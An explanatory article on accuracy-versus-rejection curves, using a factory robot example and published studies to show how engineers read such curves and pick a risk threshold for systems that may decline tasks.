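# Accuracy versus rejection curves for choosing a risk threshold in autonomous systems

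## What is an accuracy versus rejection curve?

An accuracy versus rejection curve is a graph for evaluating a system that can decline some of its tasks. The horizontal axis shows the share of tasks the system declines, and the vertical axis shows its success rate on the rest. Engineers draw the curve from test results, usually to decide how cautious a robot, classifier or software agent should be when it works unsupervised.

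*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) reviews ways to measure how well robots judge their own abilities. Its running example is a mobile robot with an arm, working in a small factory. The robot collects screws and bolts in a bin and carries the bin to a bench, where a person uses the parts to build gearboxes. Some bins are easy to lift, and others the robot is likely to drop. It can attempt or decline each lift.

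A system *rejects* a task when it declines to do it, whatever happens to the task afterwards. The factory robot might leave the bin where it is or call the person over. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) suggest that a robot could skip a poor camera image and wait for a better one. The drone in *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) switches to emergency manoeuvres. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) would pass the cases an image classifier rejects to a human specialist or to whatever system did the work before. The *rejection rate*, r, is the share of all tasks that the system rejects, and *coverage*, 1 − r, is the share it accepts.

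Rejection only helps if most of the rejected tasks would have failed, so the robot needs a *confidence score* for each task. This is a number assigned before the task's outcome is known, and it is higher when success seems more likely. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, give two reasons why a prediction may be risky. The case may be ambiguous, for example because the available measurements do not determine the right answer, or it may be novel, meaning too unlike the training data. The score can come from the system's own output or from a separate model that uses only the input. Either works for drawing a curve, which requires only a score and an outcome for each task.

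In a hypothetical test, the robot attempts 100 lifts and succeeds at 80. The engineers then calculate what would have happened if it had rejected every lift with a score below 0.7. It would have rejected 20 lifts, avoiding 12 failures but also losing 8 successes. Of the 80 lifts that remain, 72 were successes, so the *accuracy on accepted tasks* is 72/80, or 90%, and the *error rate on accepted tasks* is 10%. This limit gives one point on the curve, at a rejection rate of 20% and an accuracy of 90%, and other limits give the other points.

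### The curve as a measure of robot self-assessment

Norton and colleagues review "proficiency self-assessment", which they define as a robot's ability to predict or measure how good it is at a particular task under particular conditions. They arrange their metrics along an exchange in which the robot assesses itself and communicates the result, the human interprets it, and the robot then works out what the human intends. Accuracy versus rejection curves belong to the self-assessment stage, where they are grouped under measures of performance with mission progress (how many sub-tasks the robot has completed) and replanning triggers (how often it has to make a new plan).

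According to the review, the curve gives two kinds of information about a task. One is the range of plausible rejection rates. The review does not define "plausible", but a natural reading is that some rates can be ruled out by looking at the curve. If accuracy on accepted lifts rises until the robot rejects 30% of them and then stays level, a rate of 50% means the robot does less work without becoming more accurate. If the robot drops far too many bins when it rejects no lifts, a rate of zero can also be ruled out.

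The curve also shows what level of risk is acceptable, given the performance that people expect. Someone who needs nine lifts in ten to succeed can accept the example's 20% rejection rate, but someone who needs 99 in 100 must consider higher rates and may find that none is high enough. Norton and colleagues say that in practice the people in charge may select a single rejection rate, and the robot then rejects tasks whose risk exceeds the corresponding threshold.

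The expectation itself depends on the factory's *risk tolerance*, meaning how much failure the people responsible will accept in return for more autonomy, and testing the robot can't determine that. Another metric in the same review, the "risk-averse reward", adds up points over a series of tasks, with one value for a correct decision, another for an incorrect one and a third for making no decision. Engineers must therefore decide how heavily to penalise mistakes before they can compute it. The curve doesn't require that decision, so people who disagree about how bad a dropped bin is can use the same graph, which is why the review describes it as an evaluation across a range of risk tolerances.

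The review describes the curve in a single paragraph, without a formula or worked example, and cautions that experiments have not yet robustly validated some of the metrics it lists. It cites earlier uses of the curve in work on robot vision by Zhang and colleagues and Daftry and colleagues, and in a study by Fitzgerald, Goel and Thomaz (2018) of a robot that gets help from a human teacher.

### Before, during and after the task

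A robot can assess itself before, during or after a task. Norton and colleagues call these assessments *a priori*, *in situ* and *post hoc*, respectively. *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* (2023) makes the same division in a safety requirement that autonomous systems should identify when they will fail, are failing and have failed.

Before a task, a robot can assess itself by predicting how well it will perform. The robot in Frasca and Scheutz (2022), *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, simulates the task many times to estimate its likelihood of success, most probable point of failure and expected completion time. During the task, self-assessment lets the robot change its plan. For example, if the factory robot has failed to pick up a screw after a set number of attempts, it can ask the person for help. Self-assessment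 after the task can inform what the robot does next time.

The accuracy versus rejection curve is post hoc because accuracy can't be calculated until the tasks are over, even though the confidence scores may exist before the robot moves. The full curve also needs outcomes for the tasks that the robot would later reject. In the example, the robot attempted all 100 lifts, including the 20 with scores below 0.7. If it had declined those 20, the engineers wouldn't know that 12 of them were failures. They could still compute accuracy for stricter limits than 0.7, but the part of the curve from 0% to 20% rejection would be missing. Service records from a robot that already rejects tasks therefore provide only the more cautious end of the curve, unless someone finds out by other means how the rejected tasks would have gone.

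In robot assessment, "post hoc" means after the task, but machine learning researchers also use it to mean after training, and both senses can appear in one project. Cattelan and Silva use the term for methods that replace a trained classifier's confidence score without modifying or retraining the classifier. *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024), a paper on systems that label images pixel by pixel, similarly distinguishes adding a rejection rule to a trained model from training the model and the rule together.

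An accuracy versus rejection curve describes a system together with a particular confidence score, and a poor curve may result from either. One of the classifiers that Cattelan and Silva tested, EfficientNet-V2-XL, sorts photographs into categories. With its original confidence score, its error rate on accepted images never fell below 5%, however many images it rejected. With a score adjusted after training, it reached a 2% error rate while accepting 55.3% of the images. The adjustment changed the order in which the classifier rejected images but left its answers the same.

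In the chapters that follow, "post hoc" always has the robot-assessment meaning.

### Threshold, rejection rate and error rate

Three numbers are easy to confuse, partly because they often all lie between 0 and 1 and people loosely call each of them "the risk". In the factory example they are 0.7, 20% and 10%.

The *risk threshold* is a setting. Strictly, it is the estimated chance of failure above which the robot rejects a task. In practice it is usually a lower limit on the confidence score, such as the 0.7 in the example. The rejection rate is what that setting does to a particular batch of tasks, and the error rate on accepted tasks is how the remaining tasks turn out. Cattelan and Silva define the three separately. If g(x) is the confidence score of a case x, and t is the threshold, then

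- the system accepts x when g(x) ≥ t;
- coverage is the probability that g(x) ≥ t, and the rejection rate is one minus this;
- the error rate on accepted cases is the probability of a mistake, given that g(x) ≥ t.

You can't infer much about the rejection rate or the error rate from the value of t alone. The drone of Daftry and colleagues begins its emergency manoeuvres when a failure score between 0 and 1 rises above 0.5. This doesn't mean that the drone rejects half of its images, or that it is wrong about half of those it accepts. The scale of a score can even be arbitrary. If the factory robot's software halved every score, a threshold of 0.35 would reject the same 20 lifts, and the error rate would still be 10%.

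An error rate also doesn't determine a rejection rate. Cattelan and Silva compare two other image classifiers at an error rate of 2% on accepted images. One has to reject 38.1% of its images to reach that rate, and the other 63.8%. A designer can choose either the error rate or the rejection rate, and the system then determines the other. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both versions of the problem: cap the error rate and accept as many cases as possible, or set a minimum share of cases to accept and make the error rate as low as possible.

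Norton and colleagues blur the distinction between the rejection rate and the risk threshold when they put "rejection rates" in brackets after "risk assessments", and again when they move from selecting a rejection rate to rejecting tasks above a risk threshold. After engineers pick a rejection rate of 20% from the curve, they find the score below which 20% of the test tasks fell and use it as the threshold. The threshold then stays fixed, but the rejection rate can change. If next month's bins are heavier and more of them score below the threshold of 0.7, the robot will reject more than 20% of them.

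### Where the curve comes from, and its other names

The idea is much older than its use on robots. C. K. Chow proposed in 1957 that a pattern recognition system should leave the most doubtful cases unclassified, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described such a system's performance by the trade-off between its errors and its rejections. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) introduced curves under the name used here in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*. They had medical classifiers in mind, because withholding a classification can be safer in healthcare than giving a doubtful one. At about the same time, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the theory a second set of terms, "selective classification", "risk" and "coverage". Zhang and colleagues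 drew such curves for several vision systems, including one that labelled images from a ground robot, and Daftry and colleagues did so for a drone flying through forest. The 2022 review took the curve from these studies of perception and listed it as a measure for robot tasks in general.

As a result, much the same graph goes by several names, and some versions are mirrored or upside down.

| Name | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Example of use |
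|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-rejection curve | Rejection rate | Accuracy on accepted cases | Nadeem and colleagues |
| Error-reject curve | Rejection rate | Error rate | PRTools, a pattern recognition toolbox |
| Risk-coverage curve | Coverage | Average loss on accepted cases | Cattelan and Silva |
| Accuracy versus declaration rate | Coverage, as computed | Accuracy on accepted images | Zhang and colleagues |
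| Error versus failure rate | Coverage, as computed | Average error on accepted images | Daftry and colleagues |

"Risk" in a risk-coverage curve means the average loss on accepted cases. When every mistake counts as 1 and every success as 0, risk is the error rate. The curve then contains the same information as an accuracy-rejection curve, because the error rate is one minus the accuracy and coverage is one minus the rejection rate.

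The two robot vision papers define a rejection rate but compute coverage, the proportion of images kept. Zhang and colleagues define the declaration rate as the proportion of images on which the system gives no decision. However, their procedure keeps that proportion of the images and discards the rest, and they expect accuracy to fall as the rate approaches 1, as it would with coverage. Daftry and colleagues use the same definition and procedure, so their "failure rate" is also coverage.

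An error-reject curve may show errors as a share of accepted cases or of all cases, so the denominator needs checking. The factory robot's eight remaining failures are 10% of the 80 lifts it accepts but 8% of all 100, and the gap widens as the robot rejects a larger share of lifts.

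## How is the curve drawn and read?

To draw the curve, engineers sort the test tasks by confidence score and calculate accuracy on the whole set. Then they reject the task with the lowest score, recalculate accuracy on the rest, and repeat until one task is left. Each step adds a point to the graph. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) describes the same procedure for an uncertainty score, where the highest-scoring cases are rejected first because they are the least certain. If the score is meaningful, accuracy should rise as engineers reject more tasks.

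Suppose there are n test tasks. At a threshold t, the system accepts the k tasks that score at least t, and s of those k succeed. Then

- the rejection rate is r = (n − k) / n;
- the accuracy on accepted tasks is A = s / k.

In *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) write accuracy as a function of the rejection rate r. Since k = n(1 − r), this gives A(r) = s / (n(1 − r)). They also note that some classifiers have a built-in reject option and need retraining for every new rejection rate, so it may not be feasible to get enough points for a curve.

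At r = 1 the system accepts nothing, and the accuracy formula gives 0/0. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) leaves the value undefined, while *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) sets it to 0. Nadeem and colleagues make every curve end at 100% accuracy, and so does *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how predictable language models' mistakes are. A sudden climb at the right-hand edge of a published curve may therefore result only from this convention.

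### A ten-task example

Suppose the factory robot attempts ten lifts. The outcomes, ordered from the robot's most confident lift to its least, are S S S S F S S F S F, where S is a success and F is a failure. The table shows the effect of rejecting the lifts one at a time, starting from the right of that list.

| Rejection rate | Lift just rejected | Successes among accepted lifts | Accuracy | Perfect ordering | Chance ordering |
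|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | F | 7 of 9 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | S | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | F | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | S | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | S | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | F | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | S | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | S | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
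| 0.9 | S | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The last two columns give reference curves. A *perfect ordering* would put the three failures at the bottom of the list. The first three rejections would then remove only failures, leaving seven accepted lifts, all successful. In general, if a is the accuracy with no rejection, a perfect ordering gives an accuracy of a / (1 − r) until r reaches 1 − a, and 1 from there on.

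Rabanser and Papernot use this curve as an upper bound and measure how far a real system falls below it. At r = 0.3, the robot's accuracy is 0.14 below the bound. Swapping the fifth lift in the ranking, a failure that the robot accepts, with the ninth, a success that it rejects, would close the gap.

A real score may be unable to make that swap. The bound assumes that "all errors are avoidable given perfect confidence", as the thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) puts it. If two bins produce identical sensor readings and one slips by chance, no score based on those readings can distinguish them. Part of the gap may therefore remain however much the engineers improve the score.

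A *chance ordering* ranks the lifts at random, so on average it removes successes and failures in proportion to their numbers and accuracy stays at 0.70. In any single shuffle of the ten lifts, accuracy will vary around 0.70, and with one lift left it can only be 0 or 1.

The prediction rejection curve looks similar but has a different chance line. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), the correct answer replaces each rejected prediction, and the vertical axis shows the errors that remain. Even a useless score therefore gives a line that falls steadily towards zero. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) also notes this difference. If a person correctly redid five of the robot's ten lifts, picked at random, the expected failure rate over all ten would drop from 30% to 15%. Someone used to a flat chance line could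 mistake that drop for good self-assessment by the robot.

### What the engineers can read from it

The left end of the curve is the robot's accuracy when it attempts everything, here 0.70. From the rest of the curve, the engineers can work out how many successes they lose for each failure they avoid. The first rejection removes a failure and no successes. Removing the second failure, at r = 0.3, means losing one success, and removing the third, at r = 0.6, means losing two more.

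Larger tests often show the same diminishing returns. *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides* (2023) reports an accuracy of about 95% when the system rejects 4% of samples, 1.5 percentage points higher than with no rejection. Accuracy reaches 97.27% at a rejection rate of 16% and 99.48% at 50%. For each additional 1% of samples rejected, accuracy therefore rose by an average of nearly 0.4 points over the first 4%, but by less than 0.1 points between 16% and 50%.

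Engineers can rule out poor rejection rates with a rule from Condessa and colleagues. If two ways of rejecting let through the same number of mistakes, the one that rejects fewer cases is better, provided that a rejection is never worse than a mistake. In the example, rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 all let through one failure, so 0.3 is the best of the three. Likewise, 0.1 is better than 0.2. At 0.6, the robot has rejected every failure, so higher rates only reject more good lifts. Of the ten rates in the table, this leaves 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the choice between them depends on the factory's risk tolerance.

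A curve can also level off before it reaches 1. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 language models 524 questions each and asked them whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. Cacioli combined the two replies into a confidence score from 0 to 3. With no rejection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 92.7% correctly. Rejecting 20% of its answers raised accuracy by 3.9 points, and rejecting 30%, or about 52 more answers, raised it by 4.0 points in total.

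Two other models in the study had nearly flat curves throughout. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 96.6% of its answers. The answers it kept were right 94.3% of the time and those it withdrew were right 94.4% of the time, so its confidence did not help in deciding which answers to reject.

DeepSeek-R1's curve fell from 85.3% accuracy with no rejection to 55.1% at a rejection rate of 70% and 11.3% at 90%. The model withdrew most of its answers, and 98.6% of those were correct. A threshold on this score would have made the system worse. The score did contain information, though, since sorting the answers in the opposite order would have produced a rising curve.

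Milder reversals may be fairly common when training data are scarce. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* tested simple tree-based classifiers on 99 small data sets. About 29% of the time, the classifiers' uncertainty scores tended to be lower for mistakes than for correct answers. The paper's proposed method, which classifies a case by comparing it with known cases, reduced this to 5%.

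### Why the curve can dip

The curve can fall in places even when the score is useful. Rejecting a group of tasks lowers accuracy whenever that group has a higher success rate than all the tasks accepted before the rejection. Rejecting a single successful task therefore always lowers accuracy while any failure remains among the accepted tasks, which is why the example dips at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5.

In a test with thousands of tasks, rejecting one success doesn't visibly lower the curve. The curve dips visibly only when the system rejects a whole band of tasks that succeeded more often than those with higher scores. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) traces such dips to confident mistakes. As the threshold rises, the system rejects low-confidence successes but still accepts the confident mistakes, so mistakes make up a growing share of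 what it accepts.

Jones and colleagues tested a classifier that judged hair colour in photographs. On the group of photographs where it was least accurate to begin with, its accuracy fell as it rejected more. Accuracy over all photographs still rose, as it did on the other four data sets in the study. They also worked out when accuracy only rises or only falls as more is rejected. They counted confidence as positive for correct answers and negative for mistakes. If these values have a symmetric distribution, the result depends on the accuracy with no rejection and on a technical condition on the distribution's shape called left-log-concavity.

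In Chow's older theory, as Nadeem and colleagues summarise it, the error rate falls steadily as the rejection rate increases, so accuracy should rise steadily. But his best trade-off requires the exact probability of each class, which real systems only estimate. Even with exact probabilities, accuracy can dip slightly in a finite test, because a lift with a 60% chance of success can succeed while one with a 90% chance fails.

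### Why the right end is unreliable

Each step to the right leaves fewer tasks in the calculation. The robot's accuracy of 1.00 at r = 0.6 is based on four lifts. If its most confident lift had failed, accuracy would have been 0.75 at r = 0.6 and 0 at r = 0.9. That failure would have lowered accuracy at the left end of the curve only from 0.70 to 0.60.

Florian, Henderson and Ngai warn in *Coaxing Confidences from an Old Friend* that their curves vary more towards the right for this reason. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) leaves out the part of the curve where the system accepts less than 10% of cases, because that part is unstable and noisy.

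Cacioli's results for Gemma 3 1B show how misleading this region can be. The model answered 60.3% of the questions correctly, and its confidence was slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rejecting 20% or 30% of its answers lowered accuracy a little, but at a rejection rate of 90%, accuracy was 81.1%. That figure is based on only about 52 answers, and Cacioli treats the apparent gain as an artefact of the model's low starting accuracy. Confidence intervals, which a later chapter covers, help show when such a rise could be luck.

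### Tied scores

The ten-lift example assumes that every lift has a different score. Suppose instead that the robot can report only high, medium or low confidence, and that the first four lifts score high, the next four medium and the last two low. A threshold can't separate lifts with the same score, so the robot must accept or reject each group whole. The curve then has only three points, with an accuracy of 0.70 at r = 0, 0.75 at r = 0.2 and 1.00 at r = 0.6. The attractive point at r = 0.3 is no longer available.

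Language models often use only a few distinct values when they state their confidence as a number, which leaves the curve with few steps. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no classification tasks. Across the 25 usable combinations of model and task set, stated confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values. GPT-4o-mini used just two values on one task set, so its curve had only two steps, even though its scores ranked the cases well.

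Recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because it changes the value of each level without splitting any of them. Asking a model ten narrower questions about each case and combining the answers usually gave more than 100 levels, but it required ten calls to the model and sometimes made the ranking worse.

A coarse set of thresholds can have the same effect as a coarse score. Sun and colleagues tried 200 evenly spaced thresholds, but only about 100 fell within the scores' possible range. For the finer scores, the spacing of the thresholds therefore limited the curve's detail. Using every distinct score in the test data as a threshold avoids this.

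Comparing systems at a single rejection rate requires a rule for breaking ties between cases with equal scores. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, compares two ways of choosing which cases to accept when the system accepts only 10% of them. One uses a language model's own confidence, and the study breaks ties in whatever order most favours that method. This is cautious because the study argues for the other method.

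Another option is to break ties at random. Accuracy then stays level on average within a tied group at the top of the ranking, because the order inside the group is random. This may explain part of the flat stretch in Claude Sonnet 4.6's curve. Cacioli's score has only four levels for 524 questions, so a cut at exactly 20% or 30% probably falls inside a tied group.

### Comparing two systems

Researchers once generally assumed that the better of two classifiers would remain better when both had the option to reject. To test this, Nadeem and colleagues compared five standard classification methods and sorted the pairs of curves into three types: those that cross, those that start together and then diverge, and those that stay about the same distance apart.

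Most of the experiments used artificial data. In 72 of them, the researchers generated two classes of cases with 20 useful measurements and 380 irrelevant ones, trained the classifiers on 50, 100 or 200 cases, and tested them on 10,000. They repeated the process 100 times and averaged the curves. Another 18 experiments used artificial data modelled on gene-activity measurements from cancer patients. The researchers also tested the classifiers on three real data sets of this kind.

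Crossing curves appeared in 43 of the 90 artificial-data experiments, diverging curves in 64 and evenly spaced curves in 22. The numbers add up to more than 90 because each experiment compared ten pairs of classifiers and could show several patterns.

In one experiment, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate with no rejection, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was 85% accurate. At a rejection rate of 50%, the random forest was more accurate. Two other classifiers in the experiment were almost equally accurate with no rejection. Of these two, a linear support vector machine was more accurate at rejection rates between about 3% and 45%, and linear discriminant analysis was more accurate above 45%.

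Results like these refute the assumption that rejection leaves the ranking of classifiers unchanged, but they are weaker evidence about how often the ranking changes. Nadeem and colleagues describe evenly spaced curves as a minority, but whether they are depends on the data. Such curves appeared in 12 of the 72 purely artificial experiments and in 10 of the 16 patient-based experiments that produced results.

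In real data, Nadeem and colleagues found four crossings in a lymphoid cancer data set with 77 people and five in a colon cancer data set with 62. In the breast cancer data, with 295 patients, they describe only diverging and evenly spaced curves. Some of the crossings may be noise because the first two data sets are so small.

If two curves don't cross, the higher one is better at every rejection rate, at least on the test data. If they do cross, engineers need to know roughly what accuracy or rejection rate they will operate at. For a required accuracy, Nadeem and colleagues tell them to read across the graph at that accuracy and pick the classifier that reaches it with the fewest rejections. For a maximum rejection rate, engineers compare the heights of the curves at that rate. In the last example, the linear support vector machine is the better choice at a 20% rejection rate, and linear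 discriminant analysis is better at 60%.

### Why the horizontal axis shows the rejection rate

Engineers could instead plot accuracy against the threshold itself, showing how accurate the system is on tasks with a confidence of at least 0.5, 0.6 and so on. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue against using such graphs to compare systems, because the comparison depends too much on the scale of the confidence scores.

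Suppose the ten lifts have scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and so on down to 0.50. A second robot has the same outcomes in the same order, but all its scores are 0.10 lower. At a threshold of 0.75, the first robot accepts five lifts and is 80% accurate, while the second accepts three and is 100% accurate. The second robot looks better on a graph of accuracy against confidence, although the two are equally good at lifting bins and at ranking their lifts. Their curves are identical when accuracy is plotted against the rejection rate.

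With neural networks, this kind of difference often comes from the "temperature", a number by which the software divides the network's raw outputs before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the network look less confident without changing its answers. Networks with different temperatures have different numbers of cases above a given confidence level, so comparing them at that level means little. Ashukha and colleagues describe curves based on the rejection rate as less sensitive to temperature. Temperature can still affect these curves when there are three or more possible answers, because changing it can alter how some cases rank by confidence.

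The robot still needs a threshold while it is working. When a bin arrives, the robot can't determine whether the bin's score will be among the lowest 20% of the day, but it can check whether the score is below 0.7. Florian and colleagues drew both kinds of graph for programs that divide sentences into phrases, and they noted that a threshold on the program's probability can select reliable answers as the text comes in. Their preferred program did better than the other two on both graphs. Engineers can get the benefits of both graphs by plotting accuracy against the rejection rate and labelling each point with its threshold.

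## How is a threshold chosen from the curve?

The curve alone can't determine how cautious a system should be, so the people responsible have to add a requirement. They can set a minimum accuracy, limit the share of tasks the system may reject, or specify how serious a failure would be. Engineers then find the rejection rate that fits the requirement and convert it into a threshold.

### A minimum accuracy

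Suppose the factory wants at least 85% of accepted lifts to succeed. The engineers choose the lowest rejection rate that meets this requirement. In the ten-lift example, accuracy is 0.70 with no rejection, 0.78 at r = 0.1, 0.75 at r = 0.2 and 0.86 at r = 0.3, so they choose r = 0.3. The robot then attempts seven lifts and succeeds at six.

The engineers should check every rate in order, because the curve can dip. At r = 0.4 accuracy is back down to 0.83, so rejecting one more lift as a safety margin would break the requirement on the test data. Binary search, which tests the middle of a range and then discards half of it, would find 0.80 at r = 0.5, search only higher rates and settle on 0.6, which is twice as many rejections as necessary.

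A small change in the floor can also change the result a lot. The exact accuracy at r = 0.3 is 6/7, or 85.7%. If the factory required 86%, the engineers would have to raise r to 0.6, and the robot would attempt four lifts instead of seven. The curve's steps are smaller in a test with thousands of tasks, but it is still worth checking what a slightly lower floor would allow.

### A limit on rejections

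People often have to handle rejected tasks, and their time may be the main constraint. Hendrickx and colleagues mention a breast tumour detector whose designers chose its thresholds to limit rejections and therefore manual work.

If the person in the factory can handle at most two bins in ten, the engineers look for the highest accuracy at a rejection rate of 0.2 or less. The highest is 0.78, at r = 0.1. Raising the rate to 0.2 would lower accuracy to 0.75, because the second lift rejected would have succeeded. If several rates tie for the highest accuracy, the lowest is the natural choice. If accuracy keeps rising up to the rejection limit, that limit is the best rate.

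### A cost for failures

Unlike setting a floor or a limit, the third method requires a number for how bad a failure is. Suppose a successful lift earns 1 point, a failed lift loses C points, and a rejected lift scores 0. The "risk-averse reward" in the review by Norton and colleagues has this form, and a later chapter describes how Zhang and colleagues used such a score for vision systems.

If the robot accepts s lifts that succeed and f that fail, its total is s − Cf. The table shows the totals for a mild and a heavy penalty.

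| Rejection rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Total if C = 0.5 | Total if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 5.5 | −5 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 2 | **6** | −1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −2 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | **4** |

When C = 0.5, the best rejection rate is 0.1, which scores 6 points. When C = 4, the best rate is 0.6, which scores 4 points. At a rate of 0.6 only successes are left, so each further rejection loses a point.

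The engineers can also work out the values of C at which the best r changes. Going from r = 0.1 to r = 0.3 loses one success and avoids one failure, which is worthwhile if C is more than 1. Going from 0.3 to 0.6 loses two successes and avoids one failure, which is worthwhile if C is more than 2. The factory therefore doesn't need a precise value for C. If everyone agrees that a dropped bin is at least three times as bad as a completed lift is good, the best choice is r = 0.6.

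The same arithmetic works on published results. For the colorectal cancer system in the previous chapter, raising the rejection rate from 16% to 50% avoids about 2 mistakes per 100 samples and gives up about 32 correct diagnoses. If a rejection scores 0, the higher rate is worthwhile only when the harm of a mistake is more than about 16 times the benefit of a correct automatic diagnosis. A hospital might well judge a missed cancer to be that harmful.

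### The break-even chance of success

Stated costs also lead to a rule for a single task. If a lift has a chance p of succeeding, attempting it earns p − C(1 − p) points on average, and rejecting it earns 0. Attempting is better when

p − C(1 − p) > 0, which means p > C / (1 + C).

With C = 0.5, the robot should attempt any lift with more than a one-in-three chance of success. With C = 4, the chance has to be above 0.8.

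*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for language models that can answer a question or abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) instead starts from a required confidence t and sets the penalty for a mistake at t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a confidence of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (misprinted as 2 in the paper) and 9 points for 0.9.

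Chow's rule uses a different scale, on which the penalty is 0 for a success, 1 for a mistake and c for a rejection. The system rejects a case when its chance of a mistake is greater than c. In the factory's points, a rejection scores 1 less than a success, and a failure scores 1 + C less. Dividing both differences by 1 + C converts them to Chow's scale, where a failure has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of c = 1/(1 + C). With C = 4, c is 0.2, so the robot rejects any lift with more than a 20% chance of failure. This is the same as requiring at least an 80% chance of success.

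Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, point out that when there are only two possible answers, there is no reason to reject once c reaches 1/2. A random guess is wrong only half the time, so its expected loss is no higher than that of rejecting. This limit doesn't apply to lifts, because a classifier that is probably wrong about a yes-or-no question can switch its answer, while a robot that will probably drop a bin has no opposite lift to try. Rejection is therefore still useful at C = 0.5, which corresponds to c = 2/3, since the robot may meet a bin that it is 90% likely to drop.

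### Why the formula needs calibrated probabilities

The formula compares a confidence score with a probability, so it works only if the score is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of tasks with a score of 0.8 succeed, and likewise for other values. A search along the curve needs only the tasks' ranking by score and their outcomes, because it adds up the points the robot would have earned at each rejection rate.

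Suppose the ten lifts have the scores used in the previous chapter, from 0.95 for the first down to 0.50 for the last. With C = 4, the formula's threshold of 0.8 accepts the first four lifts and earns 4 points, the same as the search. If the software halved every score, the formula would reject every lift and earn nothing, while the search would still find a threshold that earns 4 points.

With C = 0.5 and the original scores, the formula accepts all ten lifts and earns 5.5 points, while the search earns 6. This doesn't show that the formula is wrong, because a lift with a 50% chance of success was worth attempting at that penalty and happened to fail. The search uses the known outcomes to choose its threshold, so some of its advantage may disappear on new tasks, which the next chapter examines.

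A long-standing objection to Chow's rule is that it no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows this and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues likewise consider the rule unsuitable for confidence scores estimated from data. They prefer a method that combines the stated costs with the classifier's measured rates of correct and false detections, and note that using several thresholds takes more data than using one.

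Language models provide recent examples of the problem. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models of 2025 factual questions and told them how much credit they would get for abstaining. At the levels equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four had negative totals, so they would have scored higher by rejecting every question. A negative total also means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right at the lower penalty, and fewer than 90% at the higher one. The models were too overconfident to apply the scoring rule well.

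He and colleagues trained a small model to follow an accuracy target given in its instructions. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model rejected rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, about nine points short of the highest target. They describe the formula as idealised behaviour, since a model's uncertainty may not match its true chance of being correct.

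Where scores are well calibrated, the formula handles penalties that differ between tasks more easily than the search does. If the robot loses 0.5 points for dropping a bin of screws and 4 for dropping a bin of glass gauges, it can apply limits of 1/3 and 0.8 straight away. With the search, the engineers would need a separate curve for each kind of bin.

### When the three methods lead to the same rule

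Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compared three ways of stating the problem. The cost-based version assigns a penalty to each rejection and minimises the total expected loss. The other two versions appeared in the first chapter. The bounded-error version caps the error rate on accepted cases, and the bounded-rejection version sets a minimum share of cases to accept.

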